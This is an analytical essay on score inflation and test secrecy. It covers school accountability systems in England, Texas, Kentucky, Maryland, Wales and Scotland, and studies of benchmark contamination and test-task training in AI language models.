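In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2012) show how to base teachers' bonuses only on pupils' ranks. Officials compare each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in similar classes, and record the share whom the pupil matches or beats. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of these shares. If each of 25 pupils matches or beats 60% of their peers, the sum is 15. Under the model's assumptions, this leads teachers to put the right amount of effort into every pupil. Because the scheme uses only ranks, officials never have to put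 two years' tests on one scale.

Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (*Pay by Design*, 2016) tested the bonus rule in a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China. The rule worked better than bonuses based on class averages or average gains, and pupils across the class benefited. But the trial compared ways of turning scores into pay, so it is not evidence that new items reduce coaching. Barlevy and Neal accept that their scheme does not address cheating or qualities that tests don't capture, such as creativity.

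AI models are easy to rank because they can all take the same new items at the same time. Tracking progress may also be easier than in schools. Last year's pupils have moved on, but an evaluator can give this year's test to last year's models if they are still available.

### When secrecy harms both sides

Computer scientists reached a less favourable view of secrecy by studying decisions such as loan approvals. In what they call strategic classification, applicants change how they look on paper to get approved, and the bank designs its rule expecting them to do so. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when it hides the rule minus its error rate when it publishes it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits that paper as the first to show that this price can be positive.

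For example, suppose that applicants with a true credit score of 60 or more would repay a loan and the rest wouldn't, and that anyone can add up to 20 points by cosmetic means, such as holding more credit cards. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 80, exactly those applicants who would repay can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank keeps the cutoff secret, and applicants guess from their friends' experience that it is 75. Those with true scores from 60 to 75 raise their scores to 75 and stop. Those between 75 and 80 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank turns down everyone from 60 to 80, all of whom would have repaid, so a guess that was only 5 points too low affected applicants across a 20-point range.

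Secrecy doesn't always do harm, because applicants' wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the bank's own mistakes. But in Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with real loan requests, the harm could be large, and it fell disproportionately on people with few social connections to learn from. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers applicants who learn from a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets the weights on past rules, which is a factor of ten when $\gamma=0.9$.

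This is a strong argument against hiding how a test works, but a weak one against hiding its items. The bank concealed the standard applicants had to meet, whereas an examiner can publish the syllabus, the weights and the marking rules, and conceal only which questions will come up. If the marking rules were hidden too, a developer might not know that answers in the wrong layout score zero. The developer would then be in the same position as the applicants who stopped at 75, and a capable model would score poorly.

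### Predictable draws, test tricks and rivals

The ten-topic example assumes that every topic is equally likely to appear. Keeping the paper secret achieves little if pupils can predict its topics from past papers. Suppose that past papers show one topic coming up 55% of the time and the other nine 5% each. With a reward of 10, the common topic is worth 5.5 and each of the others 0.5, so the pupil learns only the common one. The reward would have to reach 20 before the pupil learned all ten.

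The example also assumes that pupils can do well only by learning the topics. Suppose that all the questions are multiple choice, and that with 1 unit of effort a pupil can learn a trick for eliminating wrong answers that earns a fifth of the reward. With a reward of 11, learning all ten topics leaves the pupil 1 better off, but learning only the trick leaves the pupil 1.2 better off. The trick works whichever topics are drawn, so it avoids the risk of learning a topic that isn't tested. The reward would have to be 11.25 for learning the whole course to be as attractive as learning only the trick.

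An American accountancy exam suggests such tricks matter in practice. Neal reports that the pass rate on its regulation paper rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the content and format stayed roughly constant. In 2011 the examiners changed the format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in a year. The new version may have been harder, although the examiners said their scoring kept the standard constant. Neal thinks candidates had paid to learn techniques that stopped working when the format changed. Those techniques would still have worked if the examiners had kept the old format and drawn the questions at random.

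The last assumption is that the reward is fixed, but on a leaderboard it depends on rivals' scores. A developer one point behind the leader has a strong reason to cover even a topic that is unlikely to be tested, while one that is 20 points behind may gain nothing from it. Barlevy and Neal avoid this problem by comparing pupils who started at the same level, but leaderboards rank large and small developers together. The evaluator's choice of test can also change the reward, because buyers may give more weight to a score they think is hard to game.

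### A school timetable and a training budget

A school has a fixed number of teaching hours, so an unpredictable test mainly changes how teachers divide them. Suppose a class has 100 hours for ten topics, the test covers one topic, and every ten hours spent on a topic halves what the class doesn't yet know about it. If the teacher knows which topic will be tested and spends all 100 hours on it, the class scores 99.9% but has learned about 10% of the course. If the topic is drawn at random and kept secret, the teacher does best to spend ten hours on each, and the class scores about 50% and has learned about 50% of the course. Switching to the secret draw would therefore halve published results while raising learning fivefold, which would be hard for a minister to explain to the public.

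The draw could also take time from subjects outside the test. Once the teacher has spent 40 hours on a single announced topic, another ten hours would raise the score by only 3 points, so the school loses little by using them for music. If the teacher has spread the 40 hours over all ten topics, another ten would add 5 points. Testing science more broadly therefore makes an extra science lesson more valuable, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that music will lose time as a result.

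Lazear's pupil gives up altogether when the reward is too small. Teachers are unlikely to do the same, because they still have to fill their lessons. Pupils revising at home can give up, and Wiliam's customised exam would give them little incentive to keep revising.

A developer with a large training budget can buy more preparation instead of just shifting it between topics. If the reward is 1,000 and a topic costs 1 to cover, a topic with a 0.5% chance of appearing has an expected reward of 5, so the developer will cover it. A somewhat predictable draw therefore does less damage than it would in a school. But the same budget also pays for every trick that suits the test's format, and the score will still overstate the model's ability unless the evaluator varies the format too.

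Copying the question bank is a greater danger. If covering all ten topics costs 10 and obtaining the questions costs 3, a developer who cares only about the score will obtain the questions and then have nothing to gain on the test from covering the topics. A larger reward doesn't change that choice, because both routes earn the same score. The evaluator has to use each question only once, or make copying cost more than 10 through security or penalties.

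## What happened in school systems that sampled or dropped league tables

No government has switched to an unpredictable draw of questions without changing anything else about its tests. Kentucky and Maryland came closest in the 1990s, when pupils in the same class answered partly different questions and their schools faced rewards and sanctions. England and Scotland have run sample surveys with no consequences for schools, and Wales stopped publishing school results but kept the same exams. Researchers have also compared results on ordinary high-stakes tests with results on independent ones, which gives an idea of how much score inflation a sampled test would have to prevent.

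### English scores from 1995 to 2000

An audit compares gains on the test used for accountability with gains on another test of the same subject that teachers have no reason to prepare for. If pupils have learned more, scores on both should rise. On the official tests, the share of eleven-year-olds at the expected level rose from 48% in 1995 to 75% in 2000 in English, and from 44% to 72% in mathematics. *Are standards rising in English primary schools?* (Tymms, 2004) compared these results with those of ten independent projects covering nearly half a million pupils.

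The projects were very different. One gave its own tests each year to more than 5,000 pupils at the same 122 schools. Another had used the same tests in five primary schools since 1989. A third tested over 31,000 pupils a year in mathematics at the start of secondary school, after the summer holiday that followed their SATs. Tymms put the results on a scale with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) of 15 points.

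| 1995–2000 | Official gain per year | Independent gain per year | Official share at the expected level in 2000 | Share implied by independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (independent tests of reading) | About 2 points | 0.77 points | 75% | 58% |
| Mathematics | About 2 points | 1.54 points | 72% | 64% |

On these figures, real progress explains about 10 of the 27 percentage points by which English results rose, and 20 of the 28 in mathematics. The English figure needs some caution because the independent tests covered only reading, while the official one also covered writing and spelling. The limited evidence on writing suggests it really improved, and faster than reading. The mathematics projects disagreed more with one another, and an international survey of younger and older pupils found no improvement.

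Besides teaching to the test, lenient grading inflated the English results. Tymms describes a study by Massey and colleagues, who gave the 1996 and 1999 papers to equivalent groups of children in Northern Ireland. They found that the 1999 English test was graded more leniently, by about a quarter of a level, but found no such change in mathematics. Tes reported that the English pass marks in 1999 and 2000 should have been four or five marks higher, which would have cut the share of pupils at the expected level by 5 to 10 percentage points. Coaching, familiarity with the test and any real progress in writing would then account for the remaining 7 to 12 points of the 17-point gap in English.

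The pass marks probably slipped because officials compared each new test only with the previous year's. If they set the mark slightly too low one year, the error carried over to the next. Around 2001 they began to compare each test with several earlier ones, and the steep rise stopped, although the league tables continued. Tymms thinks the new procedure largely explains the change. Any test that uses new questions each year can drift like this.

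Tymms took his concerns to the Statistics Commission, an independent watchdog. The commission largely agreed with him in its report, *Measuring standards in English primary schools* (2005). According to BBC News' *School standard rise 'overstated'* (2005), the commission found that standards had risen somewhat but that the scores "substantially" overstated the rise. It wanted official statements to acknowledge the effects of teaching to the test and teaching test technique.

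The education department rejected this, citing international studies. The commission stood by its verdict but accepted that it should have considered the two subjects separately, because the evidence of overstatement was much stronger in English (Tes, *Commission stands by primary figures*). The test regulator also conceded that the English gains might have been exaggerated (Tes, 2005). *Proof of rising standards* (Budge, 2000) reported some independent support for the mathematics results, from a comparison with a separate test that found the official papers equally difficult over four years.

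Even so, the commission saw "no real alternative" to SATs for tracking standards at the time. Tymms thought the ideal alternative was to give the same secret test repeatedly to equivalent samples of pupils, at the same age and time of year. He thought the test had to be secret because teachers who know what is in it find it hard to keep that material out of their lessons, even if they try.

### Texas and the national survey

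The United States already had a survey close to that ideal. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a representative sample of pupils, each of whom answers only some of the questions. It reports results for the country, the states and some large city districts, but not for individual pupils or schools. A state's result in one subject and year group typically comes from about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026, *Two Watches*). Trained staff run the tests instead of the pupils' own teachers.

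In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues used NAEP to check the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how officials judged teachers and principals. Texas wrote new questions each year and published them afterwards, but one year's test looked much like the next.

Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texan fourth graders, aged nine or ten, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. Texan fourth graders' mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over an overlapping period, which was more than the national gain but less than the gain on TAAS.

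The two tests also led to opposite conclusions about inequality. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading between black and white Texans was about one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly. On TAAS, it had shrunk to about half that size. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. They also say TAAS may have been too easy for some pupils, which would have hidden part of the white pupils' lead.

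Score inflation that varies between schools can also distort a league table. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texan schools a few weeks after TAAS. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on TAAS mathematics had a correlation of only 0.02 with its average on the other mathematics test. For individual pupils the correlation was 0.46, so the two tests had something in common. With only 20 schools, which were not chosen to represent the state, the true correlation between school averages could easily be 0.4. Still, parents choosing among these 20 schools could have learned little from the TAAS rankings about how the schools ranked on the other test.

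Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* pointed out that this study seemed to contradict another RAND study from a few months earlier, which had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. But the earlier study compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues compared the gains on two tests within Texas. So Texas could have done well by national standards and still have had inflated state scores.

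More recent score inflation appears to be smaller. Reardon, Ho and Min compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024, using 750 two-year state trends. State trends exceeded NAEP trends by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, which would be 0.10 over four years at the same rate. The earlier four-year discrepancy in Texas reading scores was roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Some of the recent difference may exist because state tests and NAEP don't cover exactly the same content.

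The study also found that less than half of the variation between states in NAEP's two-year trends reflected real differences in progress. Most of the rest was sampling error. State tests were biased upwards but somewhat more reliable, because nearly every pupil took them. NAEP is therefore better for detecting score inflation over many years and states than for judging one state's progress over two years.

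Both SATs and TAAS used questions that pupils had never seen, yet scores on both rose faster than learning. New questions don't prevent this if they closely resemble the old ones.

### Surveys with nothing at stake

The Assessment of Performance Unit (APU) ran England's first large sample survey. The education department set up the unit in the 1970s and closed it in 1990. The APU tested national samples of pupils in several subjects and gave no results for individual schools. Tymms suggested it as a model for a new monitoring body.

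The unit was better at describing what pupils could do than at showing whether they were improving. It planned to link different years' tests with a simple form of item response theory, but dropped the idea after statisticians objected. The method assumed that questions kept the same relative difficulty, but changes in teaching could make some topics easier and others harder. A survey also needs varied settings as well as many questions, because pupils who did well on one of the unit's science tasks often did worse on another that tested the same skill in a different setting (Harlen, 2014, *Assessment, Standards and Quality of Learning in Primary Education*).

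Science later became the only SATs subject to move from testing everyone to testing a sample. Eleven-year-olds last sat a universal science test in 2009. For the next few years, pupils in 5% of schools sat a science test that outside examiners set and marked, according to Bew's progress report, *Review of Key Stage 2 testing, assessment and accountability*. From 2014 the government tested only five pupils from each of about 1,900 schools, every two years. Different pupils sat different papers, which together covered much more of the curriculum.

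In 2018 about 21% of the sampled pupils reached the expected standard in science, whereas teachers judged that 82% of all eleven-year-olds had reached it. The gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. Teachers may have been generous, the pass mark may have been too high, or the pupils may not have tried, but the results alone don't show which. The survey has not run since. Ofqual's *National assessments regulation annual report 2025* (2025) lists three subjects with externally marked tests, and science is not one of them. The science figures for 2022/23 in the Department for Education's *Key stage 2 attainment* rely on teachers' judgements.

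Many science teachers complained that schools had lost interest in the subject after the universal test ended, even though the change should have freed them from drilling. In a 2015 survey for the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, just over half of 260 primary teachers said science had become less of a priority over the previous five years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this when English and mathematics still count towards a school's published results and science does not. But the survey recorded opinions, and it can't separate the effect of sampling from that of removing school results, because both changes happened together.

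Ofqual also runs a sample test for older pupils, the National Reference Test, which since 2017 has measured English and mathematics among pupils about to take their GCSEs. Several thousand pupils at roughly 300 schools take part in each subject, and each pupil answers one of eight booklets that share some questions. Most of the questions stay the same from year to year, and schools never get them back. If pupils do better on the same questions, examiners have some evidence that higher GCSE grades are justified.

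This is close to what Tymms wanted, and it avoids the drifting pass marks of the 1990s. Its main limitation is imprecision. A year's result can have a margin of error of up to about 2 percentage points either way. The change between two years with that margin has a margin of about 2.8 points, so a real improvement of 2 points could go unnoticed. The questions will probably stay secret because few schools see them and no school has its own result to protect.

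Scotland relied on sample surveys for much longer. It set up its Assessment of Achievement Programme in 1981 and later replaced it with other surveys. The last was the Scottish Survey of Literacy and Numeracy, which ran from 2011 to 2016 and tested pupils at three ages, but only a few from each school.

The survey detected declines in numeracy and writing. The share of children in the fourth year of primary school who were doing well in numeracy fell from 76% in 2011 to 66% in 2015. In the second year of secondary school, the share writing well fell from 64% in 2012 to 49% in 2016. Schools had little reason to hide these declines, because no school could be blamed for them.

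But ministers couldn't use the survey to tell which schools or local authorities needed help. A primary school typically contributed about two pupils in each year group tested. If 70% of its pupils were doing well, a result based on two of them would have a standard error of 32 percentage points. Nicola Sturgeon's government wanted to close the gap between rich and poor pupils and thought it needed local figures to do so. It replaced the survey for that reason, not because the results were inaccurate. Every pupil in four year groups now takes standardised assessments, which teachers use alongside other evidence to judge each child's level. Scotland gained local information but lost a measure that it could compare with earlier years.

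American critics of sampling raise similar objections. In *Which of the Following Approaches to State Testing Works for U.S. Schools?*, Chad Aldeman and Dale Chu argue that state tests give parents their only credible objective information about their own child. They add that sampling would make it harder to follow small groups of pupils, and they doubt it would satisfy people who want to abolish tests. Lynn Olson and Thomas Toch, who favour sampling, reply that states could instead test every pupil every other year.

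### Whether pupils try

Pupils who know that a test doesn't count may not do their best. In 2005 Steven Wise and Christine DeMars reviewed a dozen studies that compared more and less motivated examinees. The more motivated groups scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on average, a bigger difference than the largest reading gain on TAAS. Some studies didn't assign people to the groups at random, so part of the difference may have been due to ability.

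Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues tested the effect of effort more directly in an experiment published in 2019. Just before a 25-question mathematics test, they gave some pupils $25 and told them they would lose a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank. The pupils had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test. American pupils did markedly better with the money, while pupils in Shanghai did about the same with or without it. Differences in effort may therefore explain part of the gap between countries in international surveys.

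Klein and colleagues accept that Texan pupils may have tried less hard on NAEP than on TAAS, and argue that this wouldn't distort the trend as long as effort on NAEP stayed roughly constant. That is reasonable, but effort on TAAS must also have stayed constant. If schools got better at persuading pupils to take TAAS seriously, scores would have risen for a reason other than learning or coaching, and an audit would have counted the rise as inflation.

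### Kentucky shares out some of the questions

The Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), introduced in the early 1990s as part of a complete overhaul of the state's schools, is the best-studied case of matrix sampling with high stakes. Schools could earn money if their scores rose enough and could face sanctions if their scores repeatedly failed to rise. FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program* says the sanctions included a state takeover. The tests relied heavily on written answers because the reformers wanted a test worth teaching to.

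Kentucky's official scores rose quickly. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics. But teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

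In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (RAND, 1998), Koretz and Barron examined whether the gains were real, first by comparing KIRIS with NAEP. Between 1992 and 1994, the state's fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but hardly moved on NAEP. In mathematics, from 1992 to 1996, fourth graders gained about 0.6 standard deviations on KIRIS and 0.17 on NAEP, while eighth graders gained about 0.5 on KIRIS and 0.13 on NAEP. If NAEP is a fair measure of what Kentucky's schools were trying to teach, KIRIS exaggerated progress in mathematics roughly fourfold.

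They also compared pupils' results on new questions and on questions reused from earlier years in the same test. In mathematics, pupils did better than expected on the reused questions, and the difference tended to be larger in schools whose scores had risen most. This comparison avoids many of the problems with NAEP because the same pupils answered both kinds of question on the same day, with the same reasons to try. The most likely explanation is that some teachers had remembered questions and used them in lessons.

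Some of Kentucky's progress was real, or became so later. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that the state's fourth graders improved in reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998. The gain was in doubt because NAEP had excluded some pupils with disabilities. A researcher then compared the excluded fourth graders with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

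Kentucky's experience suggests that matrix sampling alone will not stop score inflation, but it wasn't a full trial of Wiliam's scheme. On the mathematics test that Childs and Jaciw describe, six of each pupil's eight questions were the same for everyone. Teachers also knew what kinds of written answer the examiners wanted. In Wiliam's science exam, one pupil might get a chemistry paper and another a practical task, so there would be less to rehearse.

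In Education Week (2008), Koretz named KIRIS among the most serious documented cases of score inflation, even though the state had matched its test closely to its curriculum. He argued that people can inflate scores only if something about the next test is predictable, whether its content, format, style or scoring. A close match between test and curriculum doesn't remove that predictability and can increase it.

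KIRIS also lost support for reasons mostly unrelated to coaching. A computer error gave some schools lower scores than they had earned, and the state dismissed the contractor and paid the rewards it owed. The Hoover Institution cites an estimate that the system cost between $120 million and $254 million in 1995–96. A draft report to state legislators, described in Education Week (1998), recommended changes and said that without them its authors would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions". Kentucky replaced KIRIS later that year.

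### Maryland gives classmates different tests

The Maryland School Performance Assessment Program, or MSPAP, was closer to the plans of Wiliam and IPPR. From 1991 to 2002, Maryland tested pupils in grades 3, 5 and 8, aged roughly eight to fourteen. Each school randomly divided its pupils into groups, which worked on different sets of tasks over several days. The tasks could combine subjects, for example by having pupils carry out an experiment, analyse the results and write about them. The state published each school's results and could intervene in schools that did badly.

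Each pupil did only one of the sets, so the scores were designed to judge schools and were too imprecise to judge individual children. A teacher who wanted better results had to prepare the class for a wide range of long tasks. Suzanne Lane and colleagues found that mathematics scores rose faster in schools whose teachers reported using more of the kind of work that MSPAP rewarded. That is encouraging, since the state wanted teachers to set such work. But the gains were on MSPAP itself, so pupils may partly have become better at MSPAP tasks. Only an independent test could show how much of the gain carried over to other mathematics.

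Two problems ended the programme. Results in 2001 swung so sharply in some schools and districts that the state delayed publishing them while it checked for errors, and the superintendent of Maryland's largest district called for the tests to be suspended. Long tasks make such swings more likely because a school's score depends on relatively few of them, and an unusually hard one affects a third of the pupils.

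The No Child Left Behind Act became law in January 2002. It required states to test every pupil in reading and mathematics each year from grade 3 to grade 8 and to report individual results. MSPAP couldn't provide individual results, so Maryland replaced it in 2003 with shorter tests that gave every child a score. Olson and Toch note that the requirement to test every pupil is still in force, so a state that wanted to copy MSPAP today would need a change in federal law or a waiver.

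### Wales stops publishing school results

England and Wales both published secondary schools' exam results in the 1990s. Wales stopped in 2001, soon after it gained its own elected assembly, but its pupils still took GCSEs at sixteen. In a 2013 paper, Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth treated this as a natural experiment. They compared how results changed after 2001 in Welsh schools and in similar English schools, taking account of pupils' earlier attainment. If results in both countries would otherwise have followed the same path, the difference between the two changes measures the effect of dropping league tables.

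After Wales dropped league tables, its results fell by almost two GCSE grades per pupil relative to England. For example, a pupil might get a C instead of a B in two subjects and the same grades in the rest. The fall was concentrated outside the top quarter of schools, which did no worse without the tables. Pressure from parents, governors and newspapers seems to have mattered most where results were already weak.

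The main objection is that schools can inflate GCSE results. English schools were still competing in the tables, and many entered pupils for vocational courses that counted as several GCSEs. If English schools became better at this kind of gaming while Welsh schools lost interest in it, Welsh results would have fallen behind even if pupils in both countries learned the same amount. Supporters of the study point to Wales's poor results in PISA, the international survey. But Wales first received its own PISA results in 2006, five years after it dropped the tables, so they can't show whether it did better before then.

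Policy in the two countries also diverged after 1999 in other areas, including spending and how governments supported weak schools. Burgess and colleagues allowed for differences in spending, but no statistical adjustment can cover every new policy. Other evidence does suggest that accountability can improve learning. Bew's progress report cites Pam Sammons, who thought that national tests, inspection and a national curriculum had raised standards more in England than in Wales or Scotland, where governments paid less attention to accountability. It also cites Wiliam's estimate that external assessment speeds up learning by about 20%, although he warned that perverse incentives may cancel out the gain.

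### Separating the draw, the secrecy and the stakes

The systems differ in several ways at once, which limits what we can learn by comparing them.

| System | Pupils tested | Questions | Stakes for schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATs, 1995–2000 | All in the year group | Same for everyone, new each year | High |
| TAAS, Texas | All in most year groups | Same for everyone, new each year | High |
| KIRIS, Kentucky | All in certain year groups | Mostly common, some shared out, some reused | High |
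| MSPAP, Maryland | All in three year groups | Different sets for different groups | High |
| NAEP | A sample | Shared out, many withheld and reused | None |
| National Reference Test | A sample | Shared out, withheld and mostly reused | None |
| GCSEs in Wales after 2001 | All in the year group | New each year | Lower than before |

No system in the table tested only some of a school's pupils and still judged the school on the result, so there is no direct evidence on whether sampling pupils reduces drilling. NAEP and the National Reference Test sample pupils, but schools aren't judged on the results and so have no reason to drill.

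Question sampling has been only partly tested. Kentucky divided some of its questions among pupils and Texas divided none, yet both states' scores rose several times faster than their NAEP results. If dividing some of the questions had a large benefit, Kentucky's scores should have been less inflated. But the two states had different pupils, tests and rewards, so a modest benefit couldn't be detected from this comparison. Maryland's design would have been a better trial if someone had audited it as thoroughly as Koretz and Barron audited Kentucky's.

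The evidence for withholding questions is more direct. Kentucky's pupils did better on reused mathematics questions than on new ones in the same test, and neither low stakes nor a different sample of pupils can explain that gap. The comparison misses some score inflation, though, because pupils who have rehearsed the usual format will also do better on new questions in that format, as happened in England and Texas.

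*Source of Lake Wobegon* goes further and disputes that high stakes alone cause score inflation. The title refers to a 1980s scandal, when John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that almost all American states were reporting above-average results. The paper argues that if stakes were the only cause, inflation would be unrelated to other factors, such as lax test security or cheating by teachers. This is a useful challenge to plans that only lower the stakes, because a school can still reuse familiar questions out of habit or convenience. However, tight security would not have helped much in Texas, where teachers could prepare from published test papers without breaking any rules.

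Wales provides the best evidence on stakes, because the exams continued and only the publication of results changed. That evidence suggests that league tables raised exam results, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was learning. England's experience with science suggests that removing the stakes from one subject can harm that subject if the stakes remain for others. Low stakes probably explain much of why NAEP has stayed useful for so long, since no teacher gains from leaking its questions.

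A better experiment would vary the questions and keep the stakes the same. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports three pilot studies that tried something similar. A self-monitoring assessment mixes ordinary questions with audit questions, which test the same material in less predictable ways. If a school does much better on the ordinary questions than other schools with similar results on the audit questions, its pupils have probably learned something specific to the test. Every pupil takes both kinds in one sitting, so differences in effort or stakes can't explain the gap. The examiner has to keep replacing the audit questions, because teachers will start preparing for them once they become familiar.

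## Experiments that give models fresh items

AI researchers can compare a model's scores on published and fresh items, much as Koretz and Barron compared Kentucky pupils' results on reused and new questions. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the published items has probably memorised some of them.

Developers can prepare a model for a test by having it memorise the items, by training it on the format or type of task without using any of the items, or by making it better at the whole domain, which is the improvement an evaluator wants to measure. An experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows how these effects mix. Researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 published science questions, then compared it with GPT-4o mini on those questions and on 100 fresh ones.

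| Model | Published questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before the training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after the training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The training raised the small model's score by 37.5 points on the published questions and by 21 on the fresh ones, so memory of particular items accounts for about 16 points of the rise. The 21-point gain could reflect getting better at science or just practice with this type of question, and the experiment can't separate the two. The small model beat GPT-4o mini on the published questions and trailed it by 7 points on the fresh ones, although with only 100 questions that gap could be due to chance.

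### A fresh copy of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It compares models' scores on GSM8K, the public set of primary-school word problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style.

Most of the work went into making the new problems as hard as those in GSM8K. Writers saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved each new problem, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, slightly above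 the 20% expected from guessing.

The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whatever its size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both sets. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed exams, gives the largest drop as 13%, but the current version of the GSM1k paper gives 8%.

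Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to lose more points on the new problems, which suggests memorization, though the relationship was loose. Even the inflated scores reflected some ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models lost nothing, perhaps because their developers had removed GSM8K from the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small gap doesn't prove that the training data were clean, because a model that can already solve 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points by memorising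 them.

### Whether the ranking changes

A buyer choosing between models may not care about inflation that raises every score equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers of 47 publicly released models to 3,691 items from four benchmarks. They ranked the models on the original items, on paraphrases and on newly generated equivalents.

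The rankings barely differed. The ranking on the original items had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking on the paraphrases, where no model moved more than three places, and 0.972 with the ranking on the newly generated items. Of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed a clear advantage on the original items over both alternatives. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. The model's advantage over other models was 16 points when measured against the paraphrases but 6 against the new items.

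The method can detect heavy memorisation. Xiao and Cheng also analysed 74 models that other researchers had trained for an earlier study, most of them on leaked test items. Training on the leaked original test typically gave a model an extra 19 points on the original wording compared with the paraphrases. Training on the benchmark's legitimate practice items gave no such advantage. One contaminated model fell 17 places in the ranking when Xiao and Cheng scored the models on paraphrased GSM8K items instead of the originals.

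Despite its title, the study gives better evidence about rankings than about inflation. It compares each model with the others, so it can't detect inflation that they all share. The claim that scores are inflated comes from earlier research. The 47 models date from around 2024 and include none of today's leading ones. Because they range from weak to strong, the correlation stays high even if a few closely matched models change places. But a move of three places matters a great deal at the top of a leaderboard.

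More recent evidence from chemistry is less reassuring. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested 22 frontier models on predicting numerical properties of molecules, using 12 datasets. On five datasets, mostly popular ones, many models reproduced the digits of published values too often for prediction to explain. When the researchers disguised the molecules, the models recalled fewer values and their ranking changed. The disguise also altered the task, so memory may not explain the whole change. Models recalled more when they were allowed more reasoning, so a test that allows little reasoning can miss memorised answers.

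### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied preparation that uses no test items. By their definition, developers are "training on the test task" whenever they use knowledge of a test's tasks to shape training, such as by adding exam-style questions and answers to the training text. They don't consider it cheating, and compare it to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

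Developers can prepare models for a benchmark on a large scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10% of the text. For *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), researchers assembled 1,535 training tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. They checked these tasks for overlap with 3,251 benchmark items, including some from Terminal-Bench, which tests the same kind of work. Such a check can find copied items, but it doesn't remove the benefit of practising on similar tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports a similar check of about six million examples and also treats related tasks and leaked items as separate issues.

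To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which are trained on large amounts of text but not to follow instructions. For the same amount of computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the newer models led by about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

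A further experiment makes it unlikely that memory explains the newer models' lead on MMLU. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually judge a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. In that format, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers presented the same items as multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The items were the same, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format. Removing the lettered options from MMLU reduced the newer models' lead there to less than 1 point.

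Equal practice also changed comparisons between developers. The Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia beforehand, but afterward all three achieved similar scores for a given amount of computation.

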